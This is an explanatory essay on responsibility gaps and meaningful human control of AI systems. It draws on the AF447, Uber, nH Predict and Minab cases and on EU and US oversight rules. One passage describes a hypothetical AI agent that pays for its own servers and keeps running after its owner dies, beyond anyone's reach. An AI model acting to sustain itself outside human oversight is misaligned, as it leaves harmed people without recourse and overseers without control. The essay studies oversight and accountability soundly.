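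The second premise is weaker for software that stops learning before anyone uses it. If the weld software changes only when the supplier updates it, the company can test each version before relying on it. The company still can't inspect a neural network to find out why it made a particular mark. Testing can measure how often the software fails, but it can't predict which weld the software will get wrong next.

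Matthias argued that knowing a system's failure rate does not settle who is responsible for its errors. Even if 97% of lifts perform within 1% of their best, he wrote, errors can still happen. Much of the later debate is about whether he was right to dismiss this kind of knowledge.

### Risks, bridges and tragic choices

People are often held responsible for the risks they take, even when they can't predict the results. A firm that blasts rock beside a village doesn't know which windows will break, but it knows that some may. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich similarly argues that a commander can be responsible for what an autonomous weapon does, even without being able to foresee it, because the harm depends on the order to use the weapon. Sven Nyholm compares the users of such machines to supervisors, who set the goals, watch the work and can stop it.

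Suppose the pipeline company knows that its software misses 5% of cracks. It can't tell which cracks the software will miss, but it chose to use the software anyway, so it is responsible for taking that risk. The company can be responsible for the risk without deserving blame for a leak. If the engineer working alone would have missed 20%, and nothing better was available at a reasonable cost, the company chose well. It may still owe the victims compensation and an explanation.

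Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller think such cases are nothing new. Bridges sometimes collapse even though nobody was negligent, and society accepts this if engineers have reduced the risk as far as they can, both overall and for each person exposed to it. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this nearly assumes what Simpson and Müller need to prove. Engineers have long-established standards of reasonable care for bridges, but people still disagree about what reasonable care requires when many companies contribute to an unpredictable system.

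That objection is fair, but it is a reason to set better standards, not to conclude that nobody can be responsible. Matthias's robot dog is also less troubling than it looks. The maker could not have predicted galloping, but anyone who sells a robot that learns new ways to move around children can predict that some of them will be dangerous, and can limit its speed. Harm of a kind that nobody could have expected even after careful testing is still possible, but it is much rarer than Matthias implies.

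Daniel Tigard argues that there is no responsibility gap, because responsibility includes more than blame for the past and is flexible enough to cover new technology. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) describes his proposal as corrective and forward-looking. After a leak, for example, we can require someone to explain what happened, repair the software and prevent another leak. These steps are worth taking even if nobody was at fault, but they would not satisfy a victim who wants to know whether somebody wronged them.

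John Danaher argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome because, as *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) summarises his view, they can relieve people of the burden of tragic moral choices. A doctor with one ventilator and two dying patients, for example, may feel guilty for years whichever patient she chooses, and might be better off if a machine chose. But somebody still has to decide how the machine ranks patients, so part of the burden moves to that person. The argument also works only when every option is terrible. A company that left its repair threshold to the software could not use this argument as an excuse, because setting a threshold is an ordinary business decision.

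### Four gaps

Matthias focused mainly on blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four kinds of responsibility that AI can weaken, and argue that each has its own causes.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who can fairly be blamed for a harm | A crash of an automated car that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their own decisions to others | A doctor who cannot tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis |
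| Public accountability | Explanations that public bodies owe to citizens | A state that allocates welfare with a contractor's software, which the contractor cannot or will not explain |
| Active responsibility | Awareness of duties to prevent harm, or the ability and motivation to carry them out | A manager who sincerely believes that a product's effect on privacy is not his concern |

The gaps can occur separately. A doctor who follows an opaque but well-tested system may be unable to explain a correct diagnosis, even though there is no harm to blame anyone for. In the welfare example, someone may well be at fault, but citizens cannot find out who. Large organisations produced such gaps long before computers could learn, because many people each contributed a little to a bad result. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands.

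A remedy for one responsibility gap may do little to close another. Software that explained its diagnoses would help the doctor talk to patients, but wouldn't make the manager care about privacy. A law that made manufacturers pay for every accident would compensate victims without showing that anyone deserved blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call the hope for a single technical or legal fix "solutionism", and prefer to design the whole arrangement of people and machines for meaningful human control.

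AI agents make some of these gaps harder to close. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies Matthias's argument to criminal law, where an AI agent lacks the legal personhood and intent needed for guilt, and its users and developers don't fully control it. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then harms someone, there may be no person to sue. They suggest borrowing from maritime law, which lets a court seize and sell a ship to pay a claim when its owners are out of reach. A court could similarly seize an agent's funds or shut down its software.

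This could compensate victims of an agent that has money and no traceable owner. But if a company owns the agent, it could give the agent a small bank account and let it take the blame. The maritime rule makes sense because a ship is usually worth a lot and its owners are hard to reach, whereas a company that runs weld software is easy to reach. In an interview with The Irish Times (2023), Matthias said that closing the gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple.

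### Moral crumple zones

When nobody clearly deserves blame, people may still look for someone to punish. Danaher has warned that this can produce scapegoats. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a system they had little control over fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the companies behind it.

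In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a report on drone swarms in disaster response, Longo (2026) expects the operator nearest the system to be blamed unless organisations specify in advance who is accountable for what. He adds that operators may remain formally responsible while losing any practical chance to interrupt or disagree. This crumple zone resembles Woods's double bind, but it concerns what happens to people after a decision rather than how they make it.

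Elish's definition has two parts: the person had little control, and the person took the blame. Two well-documented accidents each fit it only partly.

On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and two co-pilots had to fly by hand, at night and at high altitude, while the captain was resting. One of them pulled the nose up and the aircraft stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. The crew never recognised the stall, and the Airbus A330 hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

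The French accident investigation agency, the BEA, listed the pilots' inappropriate control inputs and their failure to recognise the stall among the causes. It also described what had made those mistakes more likely. The pilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed readings. The stall warning stopped when the measured speed fell very low and came back when a pilot lowered the nose, so the correct action seemed to set off the alarm. At times, the guidance display also indicated that they should pull up.

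After the autopilot disconnected, the pilots' inputs determined the flight path, so their causal share over those minutes was close to 100%. They also had full authority and working controls, and other crews had lost their airspeed readings in similar conditions and flown on safely. But the pilots had confusing information and had never practised for this situation, so they had much less control than their causal share suggests. A person can therefore have a high causal share and still fit the first part of Elish's definition.

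The second part fits less well. Many accounts of the accident concentrated on pilot error, but the official investigation looked well beyond the pilots, and Airbus and Air France stood trial for involuntary manslaughter. In April 2023 a Paris court acquitted both. It found that they had been negligent, but that the link between their negligence and the crash was only probable, and criminal law required certainty. It did hold them liable under civil law. Prosecutors appealed, and an appeal court tried both companies again in late 2025.

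In the other accident, on 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and never correctly predicted her path. It was not designed to account for pedestrians outside a crossing. Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking during automated driving, and had programmed its own system to wait one second before reacting to an emergency, to avoid braking for false alarms.

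Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was supposed to watch the road and take over if needed. The NTSB named her failure to do so as the probable cause of the crash. She had been looking at her phone throughout the trip, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. It also found that Uber had contributed to the crash by assessing risks inadequately, overseeing drivers poorly and failing to deal with automation complacency. Uber had recently reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one.

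Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within weeks of the crash, and in 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

Vasquez had a clear duty, working brakes and enough time, so she does not fit the first part of the definition well. But Uber had given her the kind of monitoring job that, as Bainbridge warned, even motivated people do badly. Vasquez's fault explains why she was convicted, but not why she was the only one. The term "moral crumple zone" fits this case if it means that one person took more than her fair share of the blame, but not if it implies that she was blameless.

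The Boeing 737 MAX is a clearer case of people who lacked control. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes how Boeing added a subsystem to the aircraft and told regulators that the same subsystem had worked well in a military tanker. The 737 MAX version differed in important ways that Boeing did not explain to pilots, and a series of fatal accidents followed. Nobody could reasonably expect those pilots to manage a system whose behaviour Boeing had not described to them.

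Kroll and colleagues draw on the study of past disasters to argue that investigators should normally assume operators acted in good faith and did their best with the information they had. Many accidents happen even when every part of the system works as its designers intended. Kroll and colleagues accuse current approaches to AI safety of pushing responsibility onto front-line developers and users, for example by relying on users to monitor a system after its release.

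This approach is better for preventing accidents than for deciding who owes what to whom. If an investigator can always find a cause further back in the organisation, the operator's own choices may seem not to matter, although they did matter in Tempe. One practical test is how often other trained people in the same position would have failed. The main fault lies with whoever designed the job if most would have failed, and the individual has more to answer for if few would have. Engineers who sign off work also have duties under professional liability.

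### How people assign responsibility

Managers, jurors and the public often judge much faster than investigators, who can spend years on a case. Experiments on whether people blame machines less than they blame other people have produced conflicting results. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* mentions one study in which participants held an automated car less responsible than a human driver for an equally serious accident, and another in which participants judged a crash more harshly when automation caused it than when a person did.

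Part of the explanation may be that people care more about what an agent did than about what kind of agent it was. *Who's to Blame?*, by Meier, Wylie and Laham, reports three studies in which 628 participants judged descriptions of people and machines that either met or broke the expected standards in driving, medicine and the military. Participants gave more blame to those that broke the standards, and the increase was about the same for people and machines. Blaming one also reduced the blame they gave to the other. If this holds in real cases, a company has a reason to draw attention to an operator's mistakes.

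Adding a supervisor to an AI system also seems to shift the responsibility people assign towards that person and away from others who might be liable. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* reports that participants held the supervisor more responsible for a wrongful action when the AI was supervised than when it was fully autonomous, and held everyone else connected with the system who might be liable less responsible. Some of this shift is reasonable, since a supervisor who can stop a machine ought to answer for not stopping it, but it is unfair when the supervisor had no real chance to do so.

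People may still put most of the blame on a person when they know that automation limited what that person could do. PAVE's *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* summarises a study in which participants divided responsibility for a crash among the driver, the car and its manufacturer. They blamed the driver most, although they recognised that automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash.

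Douer and Meyer (2020), in *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, compared people who make decisions with people who watch them. They put 60 students into pairs and repeated part of the rectangle experiment. In each pair, one student, the actor, made the decisions while the other sat behind and watched. All actors had a sensitivity of 1. Afterwards, both students rated how much the actor had contributed on a 1-to-7 scale.

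| | Less accurate system | Accurate system |
|---|---|---|
| Best share for the actor | 69% | 12% |
| Actor's actual share | 81% | 49% |
| Actors' rating of their own contribution | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Observers' rating of the actor's contribution | 4.2 | 3.1 |

Both groups noticed that the actor contributed less with the better system, but the observers saw a smaller difference. Douer and Meyer warn that managers may similarly blame users who were right to trust a good system. They had previously found that managers in a factory held control-room operators more responsible for bad outcomes than was justified.

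The warning is sensible, but this experiment gives it only limited support. A rating of 3.1 out of 7 does not correspond to a percentage, so we can't tell whether the actors or the observers were closer to the truth. The actors kept about half of the decision when they should have kept an eighth, so they may have underestimated their own influence. They also tended to blame the less accurate system for bad results, and rated it below themselves although it was as good as they were.

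How responsible people feel also depends on the choices they have. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations, such as bad weather. The screen always showed six possible actions, but for some participants an AI had greyed out the supposedly unsafe ones, leaving four, two or only one. Everyone could also reject all the actions. The correct action was available in the first nine situations, but every action in the tenth led to a crash, so that all participants had a failure to judge.

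Participants with only one available action felt less responsible for the crash than the others did. They also felt that they had understood less and done less to cause it. They could still reject the action, but did so in only 22 of about 700 decisions. Their causal share by the entropy formula would have been close to zero, so their feeling was roughly accurate.

In this experiment, giving participants four or two actions to choose from instead of six made no significant difference to how responsible they felt or how well they decided. Only participants given a single action made better and safer decisions, and the AI had effectively made those decisions for them.

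It is less clear whether the participants shifted their responsibility to anyone else. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not change significantly. According to the abstract, ratings of the AI's responsibility did not change either, but the results section reports a significant difference between participants with one action and those with six. The participants had no expertise with drones and nothing at stake, so a professional who expected an investigation might feel differently.

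Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options as long as people keep a meaningful choice, but warn against "pseudo-choices". Participants with two options felt about as responsible as those with six, so a company could make its operators feel responsible for a result by adding a second, obviously useless option to the screen, without giving them any more control.

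## What counts as meaningful human control

Operators who have only a pseudo-choice lack meaningful human control, which is enough control to justify holding a person responsible for what a system does. The phrase comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, which, once launched, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Article 36, a British campaign group, began using it in about 2013, and it soon became common at United Nations meetings on conventional weapons.

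Critics of fully autonomous weapons feared that the weapons could not tell civilians from combatants and that nobody would be responsible for wrongful deaths. Some also held that no machine should decide to kill, however accurate it was. Denmark told other states that all use of force must remain under meaningful human control, and by November 2015 nine states had called for a ban on such weapons. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) pointed out in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that policymakers and engineers had no detailed theory of what the phrase meant, so they could not turn it into rules or designs. The philosophers proposed two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing.

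### Tracking and tracing

Both conditions come from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that people are responsible for an action only if it results from a way of deciding that responds to reasons and is their own. A person with severe agoraphobia may see good reason to help a stranger in the street and still be unable to go outside, so their way of deciding does not respond to that reason. People who settle an important matter by tossing a coin cannot blame the coin, because they chose to rely on it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the theory to decisions that people make through machines.

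Tracking requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that matter for them. Good results alone do not show that it does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but had learned to look for snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. In their military example, a system that checks a target for children should report children if and only if they are there.

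Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but think its use is the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. No single person meets both requirements, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say a responsibility gap results.

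Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. Suppose a pipeline company lets software approve welds without a person signing off. The chief engineer has tested the software on welds she later cut open, set a stricter threshold near schools, and made the software hold any weld on an unfamiliar type of pipe. She knows roughly how many cracks it misses, accepts that she must answer for them, and can stop it at any time. This arrangement plausibly meets both conditions.

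At another company, an engineer signs for each of 1,000 welds. Most of the software's training images of cracked welds came from one old scanner, so the software partly learned to recognise the scanner. The engineer sees only "cracked" or "sound" and assumes the supplier has dealt with any faults. The supplier knows about the scanner but assumes the engineer will catch mistakes. The software does not track cracks, and nobody both understands it and accepts responsibility for it, so the arrangement fails both conditions even though the engineer signs for every weld.

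Some participants in the weapons debate, including Peter Asaro, held that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Mark Roorda replied that commanders could keep control by following NATO's targeting procedures before they launch a weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that people can control a system from a distance, but doubt that existing procedures are enough. A commander would have to judge, among other things, whether civilians were nearby, whether the enemy could tamper with the software and whether anyone could switch the weapon off in time.

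People can also improve tracking by changing a system's surroundings. An automated car that responds poorly to cyclists could stay under meaningful human control in a lane that cyclists cannot enter.

### How much responsiveness is enough?

The main objection to these conditions is that they are hard to measure. No system responds to every relevant fact, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that somebody must set a reasonable threshold for each purpose, but they do not say where to set it. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) also found an ambiguity in existing accounts and tried to resolve it to make the accounts easier for designers to apply.

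A company can test part of the tracking condition by planting known cracks among ordinary welds, but however many it plants, it tests only the kinds of crack that somebody thought to include. If the software finds all 60 planted cracks, it may still miss about 5% of such cracks in general, because software with that miss rate would find all 60 about one time in 20. To rule out a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 with the same confidence, the company would need to plant about 3,000 cracks and the software would have to find them all.

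Tracing is even harder to test. An examiner can ask the chief engineer to predict where the software will fail and compare her answers with the results. But whether she accepts responsibility depends partly on what she believes, and she has an obvious reason to say she accepts it.

A more basic difficulty is whose reasons count. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow a system to track the reasons of a designer, a legislator or anyone else relevant, even if those reasons are bad. In their example, a commander knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war to carry out an unlawful attack. The weapon is under meaningful human control, and the commander is guilty. This assigns responsibility correctly, but it means that a system under meaningful human control is not necessarily safe or fair. People who agree on all the facts about a system can also disagree about whether it meets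 the tracking condition, because they disagree about which reasons it should follow.

Because of these problems, the conditions work poorly as a pass-or-fail test, but they are still useful for comparing designs. We can tell without an exact threshold that the chief engineer has more control than the engineer with 1,000 signatures.

### The conditions of real review

When an organisation does rely on a person to check individual decisions, a more practical test is whether that person could have noticed and changed a wrong one. This takes five things.

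| Condition | What the reviewer needs | How it might fail on the pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Evidence about the case besides the machine's verdict | The engineer sees "sound" but no image |
| Competence | The ability to recognise an error | A trainee has never learned what a crack looks like |
| Time | Long enough to examine the cases that need it | The schedule allows 29 seconds per weld |
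| Authority | The power to change the result | Only the site manager can hold a weld back |
| Freedom from penalty | No punishment for reasonable disagreement | The company marks down engineers who often overrule the software |

Having more than enough of one condition for meaningful control cannot make up for lacking another. For example, giving an engineer an hour to review each weld doesn't help if the engineer cannot see the images. Penalties for using authority are the easiest failure to miss, because the written procedure may give the reviewer full authority while a bonus scheme in another document discourages its use.

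A company that doesn't penalize engineers for disagreeing with the software can still reasonably ask them to justify a bad decision, as long as it examines their reasons and applies the same standard to engineers who wrongly agreed with the software. Counting disagreements is different, because the count includes cases where the engineer was right.

### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

A lawsuit in Minnesota concerns whether doctors or software decided when an insurer would stop paying for care. UnitedHealth Group's subsidiary naviHealth uses a tool called nH Predict to estimate how long patients will need to stay in a nursing facility after leaving hospital, by comparing them with a database of 6 million earlier patients. The patients belong to Medicare Advantage plans, through which private insurers provide public health insurance, mainly to older Americans.

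The best evidence about what naviHealth told its staff comes from Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the news site STAT, whose 2023 articles appear on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. They obtained internal documents showing that naviHealth's 2022 target for case managers was to keep stays within 3% of the days the algorithm projected. For 2023, naviHealth narrowed the target to less than 1%.

The target covered a case manager's patients as a group. If the algorithm projected a total of 100 days for ten patients, they could stay 101 days in total. One patient could stay much longer than projected, but only if others did not. A case manager who spoke to Ross and Herman had 27 patients, one of whom had a projected stay of 17 days. If all 27 had the same projection, a 1% margin would give them fewer than five extra days to share.

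A spokesperson for naviHealth did not deny that the target existed, but said that it used company-wide data, was one of several performance measures and did not apply to any individual patient's care. In its *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), UnitedHealth Group told the court that only physicians refuse coverage, and that they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient "without relying on nH Predict". Case managers may approve a longer stay but not refuse one. According to the company, they use the tool to plan for patients' discharge and to help set dates for reviewing their cases.

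No court has decided who is right. The patients' original *Complaint* (2023) alleges that UnitedHealth deliberately used targets to limit employees' freedom to depart from the algorithm. In February 2025 a judge ruled that federal law blocked most of the claims but let two contract claims continue, as The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025) reported. In its *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota told UnitedHealth to hand over documents about the tool's purpose, including whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions, and about how naviHealth evaluated and paid the relevant staff. The court postponed deciding whether nH Predict determines coverage. The parties were still litigating in August 2026, when the patients filed their *Plaintiffs Response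 to Motion to Amend* (2026).

Medscape's *UHC Accused of Using AI to Skirt Doctor Orders, Deny Claims* traces the lawsuit's widely quoted 90% error rate for nH Predict to the share of appealed denials that reviewers reversed. Only 0.2% of policyholders appeal. Out of 10,000 denials, that would mean about 20 appeals and 18 reversals, with no information about the other 9,980. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the overall error rate could be far lower.

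The evidence about working conditions is more informative. The case managers were licensed health professionals, so most of them could probably recognise a patient who was not ready to leave. But according to Ross and Herman, they had less time and freedom to disagree. The case manager with 27 patients had 40 during one recent week. Former staff said that missing the target could lead to discipline, and Amber Lynch, a former case manager, said naviHealth dismissed her for missing performance goals, including this one. She had also missed paperwork deadlines, so the target may not have been the only reason.

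The physicians had the authority, but they may not always have used the information. In 2021, when staff complained that one physician kept overturning their recommendations for further care, a supervisor replied that the physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". But a naviHealth manager told Ross and Herman that the company trains physicians to read all the documents. There is some evidence that a physician used the projection itself. In 2019, a naviHealth medical director cited the algorithm's estimate of 16.6 days when asserting that an 85-year-old woman no longer qualified for care. UnitedHealth had not yet bought naviHealth, and the woman had a different insurer.

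Human control could be weak even if UnitedHealth's defence is entirely true. Physicians review the cases that case managers refer to them, using records the case managers have assembled. A target can therefore affect which cases physicians see, and when, even if no physician looks at the projection. The contract claims concern whether physicians and clinical staff made the decisions, as promised in the insurance documents, so UnitedHealth could win the case without showing that the targets left staff free to disagree.

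The case also shows why it matters whose reasons a system tracks. A tool that shortens stays may track an insurer's wish to save money very well. But under Medicare's rules, coverage depends on whether a patient needs skilled care every day, and staff complained about two patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics when the algorithm projected that they could go home. A projection based on similar patients does not account for that need unless somebody who knows about it can change the discharge date without being penalized.

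### Maven and the school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles struck a primary school in the southern town of Minab. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with help from Palantir's Maven Smart System, software that combines more than 150 kinds of data for planning and targeting.

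The Pentagon has not released its investigation, so much of what is known about the causes comes from unnamed officials who took part in it.

| Point | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The building was a working school, separate from the military base beside it | Commercial satellite images showing dividing walls by 2017 and play markings in 2018; the school's website | Established |
| The United States fired the missiles | Officials in the investigation; United Nations investigators | Well supported, but the US government has not publicly accepted responsibility |
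| Military records still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, although an analyst had noticed changes in 2019 | Unnamed officials and earlier press reports | Reported |
| Some staff relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag outdated intelligence | Unnamed officials | Reported; Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault |
| An AI system chose the school without a human decision | None published | Not established |

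The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* makes the last point explicitly, and quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, as saying that people keep the final authority over what to attack. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reports that Maven used Anthropic's Claude to rank targets, but nobody has shown what part, if any, Claude played in the Minab strike.

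The officials' account of the planning is the better evidence of time pressure. They told the Los Angeles Times that staff used to spend hours preparing lists of proposed targets, and that Maven condensed much of this work into several minutes. The overall pace of a thousand targets in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds, is weaker evidence. It does not show how long anyone spent on the school, because planners chose targets in advance and many people worked at once.

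If the officials are right, people approved the strike through the usual stages of assessment, but they relied on inaccurate information. Another officer who approved the target from the same record would probably have made the same mistake, even with an hour to think about it. To catch the error, somebody had to compare the record with a recent image or with the analyst's note, which was in a system that did not connect to the main database. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of the Pentagon's units for preventing civilian harm, cutting Central Command's team from ten people to one. Nobody from these units reviewed the site, and it is unclear whether a review would have caught the error.

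On this account, the arrangement failed to track the presence of children at a target, the same fact Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven had used as an example. It may also have failed the tracing condition. Staff reportedly expected Maven to flag stale intelligence, while Palantir says that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", so each side could have left the check to the other. According to a person familiar with the work, Palantir has since added a function that looks for such inconsistencies.

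Former military officials told the news site Semafor that humans, not AI, were to blame, Military Times reports. If the leaked findings are accurate, both played a part, because relying too much on software is a human failure that a rushed schedule and unclear duties make more likely. Legal responsibility is a separate matter. UN investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* describes this finding as non-binding.

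### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act turns parts of this idea into law, and its Article 14 covers human oversight. The Act applies to high-risk AI systems, which include some products' safety components and systems for sensitive uses such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings. It excludes AI used exclusively for military purposes, so it would not apply to a purely military system like the one used against Iran.

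| Clause | What it requires |
|---|---|
| 14(1) | Providers must design systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use |
| 14(2) | Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including under foreseeable misuse |
| 14(3) | Measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context; the provider builds them in, identifies them for the deployer to carry out, or both |
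| 14(4)(a) | Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits and watch for faults |
| 14(4)(b) | They must be able to remain aware of automation bias |
| 14(4)(c) | They must be able to interpret the output correctly |
| 14(4)(d) | They must be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, or not use the system at all |
| 14(4)(e) | They must be able to intervene or bring the system to a safe stop |
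| 14(5) | At least two competent people must separately confirm a remote biometric identification, such as a face match, before anyone acts on it; there are exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum |

An amending law called the Digital Omnibus took effect in July 2026. It changed the timetable for high-risk duties, but the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as of 27 July, marks no changes to the article itself. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses that the Act lists and 2 August 2028 for AI in products with their own safety laws, such as lifts.

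The clauses cover information and authority well. Article 26(2) adds competence by requiring deployers (the organisations that use a system) to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article mentions giving overseers enough time or protecting them from penalties. A court might read both into "support" or "effectively", but a company could follow the list closely and still give its reviewers 29 seconds per case.

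The clause on automation bias has a similar weakness. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the clause is the first rule in EU law to name a cognitive bias. The clause places the duty on providers, who control the screen and the instructions, but deployers control many of the causes, including workload, training and whether staff must answer for results. Laux and Ruschemeier think deployers plausibly have a matching duty under Article 26(2), though this is not explicit in the text.

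The clause also requires only that people can remain aware of the bias, not that they show less of it. A provider could read this as requiring no more than a warning in the manual. Laux and Ruschemeier reject this reading because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, and they argue for measures that make the bias less likely. They also warn that a provider that fears a fine could design a system to encourage people to overrule it, which would expose the people affected to more human errors.

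Enforcement would be difficult under either reading. One bad decision rarely proves automation bias, and repeating the decision as an experiment would usually cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who could look for signs such as a series of approvals only seconds apart.

Sometimes nobody can say which decision was correct. In an example from Laux and Ruschemeier, a hiring system selects three of ten women and four of ten men for interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the 80% that the provider has set as its standard of fairness. A reviewer might still consider the selection fair because there are so few candidates, and EU discrimination law does not require the reviewer to follow the provider's figure. It would be hard to prove that this reviewer had relied too much on the machine. To help with such problems, Laux and Ruschemeier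 want the technical standards for the Act to refer to the latest research on automation bias.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

An older EU law already limits fully automated decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with explicit consent. If the basis is a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

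An organisation could try to evade a rule on "solely" automated decisions by adding an employee who approves everything. European data protection authorities anticipated this, and their guidance requires a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice narrowed the loophole further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied a score for her. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and that the bank made the decisions. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Under SCHUFA's reading, neither company might have had to meet the article's requirements, because SCHUFA would have made no decision and the bank's would not have been solely automated.

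Under the judgment, the decision is the step that determined the result, even if a person signed off afterward. By the same reasoning, if a European insurer's doctors drew strongly on a projected discharge date, the projection might count as the decision. However, the court did not say how strong that reliance must be. A bank that refuses nearly everyone with a low score clearly relies on the score strongly enough, but one that reverses a fifth of those refusals might not.

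In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 to set out when solely automated decisions are allowed, instead of starting from a right not to be subject to them. The new wording would also let a company treat such a decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. A lender could automate its refusals more easily, though applicants would keep the right to human intervention.

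### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The US military uses a looser standard. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each attack, and the appropriate level can vary with the weapon and the situation. This flexibility has some justification, since a ship's defences may have only seconds to stop a missile, while planners can spend days deciding whether to attack a building.

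"Judgment" also differs from "control". A commander might exercise good judgment in launching a weapon that nobody can call back. The directive mandates testing and training too, so it covers part of what tracking and tracing require, but it does not define how much human judgment is enough.

Its main subject is weapons, but Minab shows how much can go wrong before anyone launches one. When a person has approved the coordinates a Tomahawk flies to, the missile raises few questions about autonomy, even if software helped put a school on the target list. A strike like that would appear to involve plenty of human judgment under a rule that covered only the missile.

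### Oversight as an excuse

Ben Green thinks that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and argued that people mostly cannot provide the oversight the policies require, so the rules legitimise flawed systems. An agency can adopt an algorithm it could not otherwise defend because a person will supposedly catch the mistakes. If that person misses one, they become a moral crumple zone and take the blame for the system's failure.

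Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to give evidence that its form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan before the agency could go ahead.

Green's criticism applies to oversight that nobody has tested. Defenders of oversight can point out that people sometimes succeed at it, as the endoscopists in Campagner and colleagues' data did when they improved on a machine that performed worse than they did. Green's proposal would allow an arrangement like theirs, because the hospital could show that it worked.

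The law may also demand more than Green's criticism assumes. If Laux and Ruschemeier are right that Article 14 requires effective oversight, a company that merely appoints a reviewer breaks it. However, they also show that the breach would be hard to prove. Green would avoid much of this difficulty by requiring evidence of effective oversight before anyone uses the system, while the burden of proof is still on the organisation that wants to use it.

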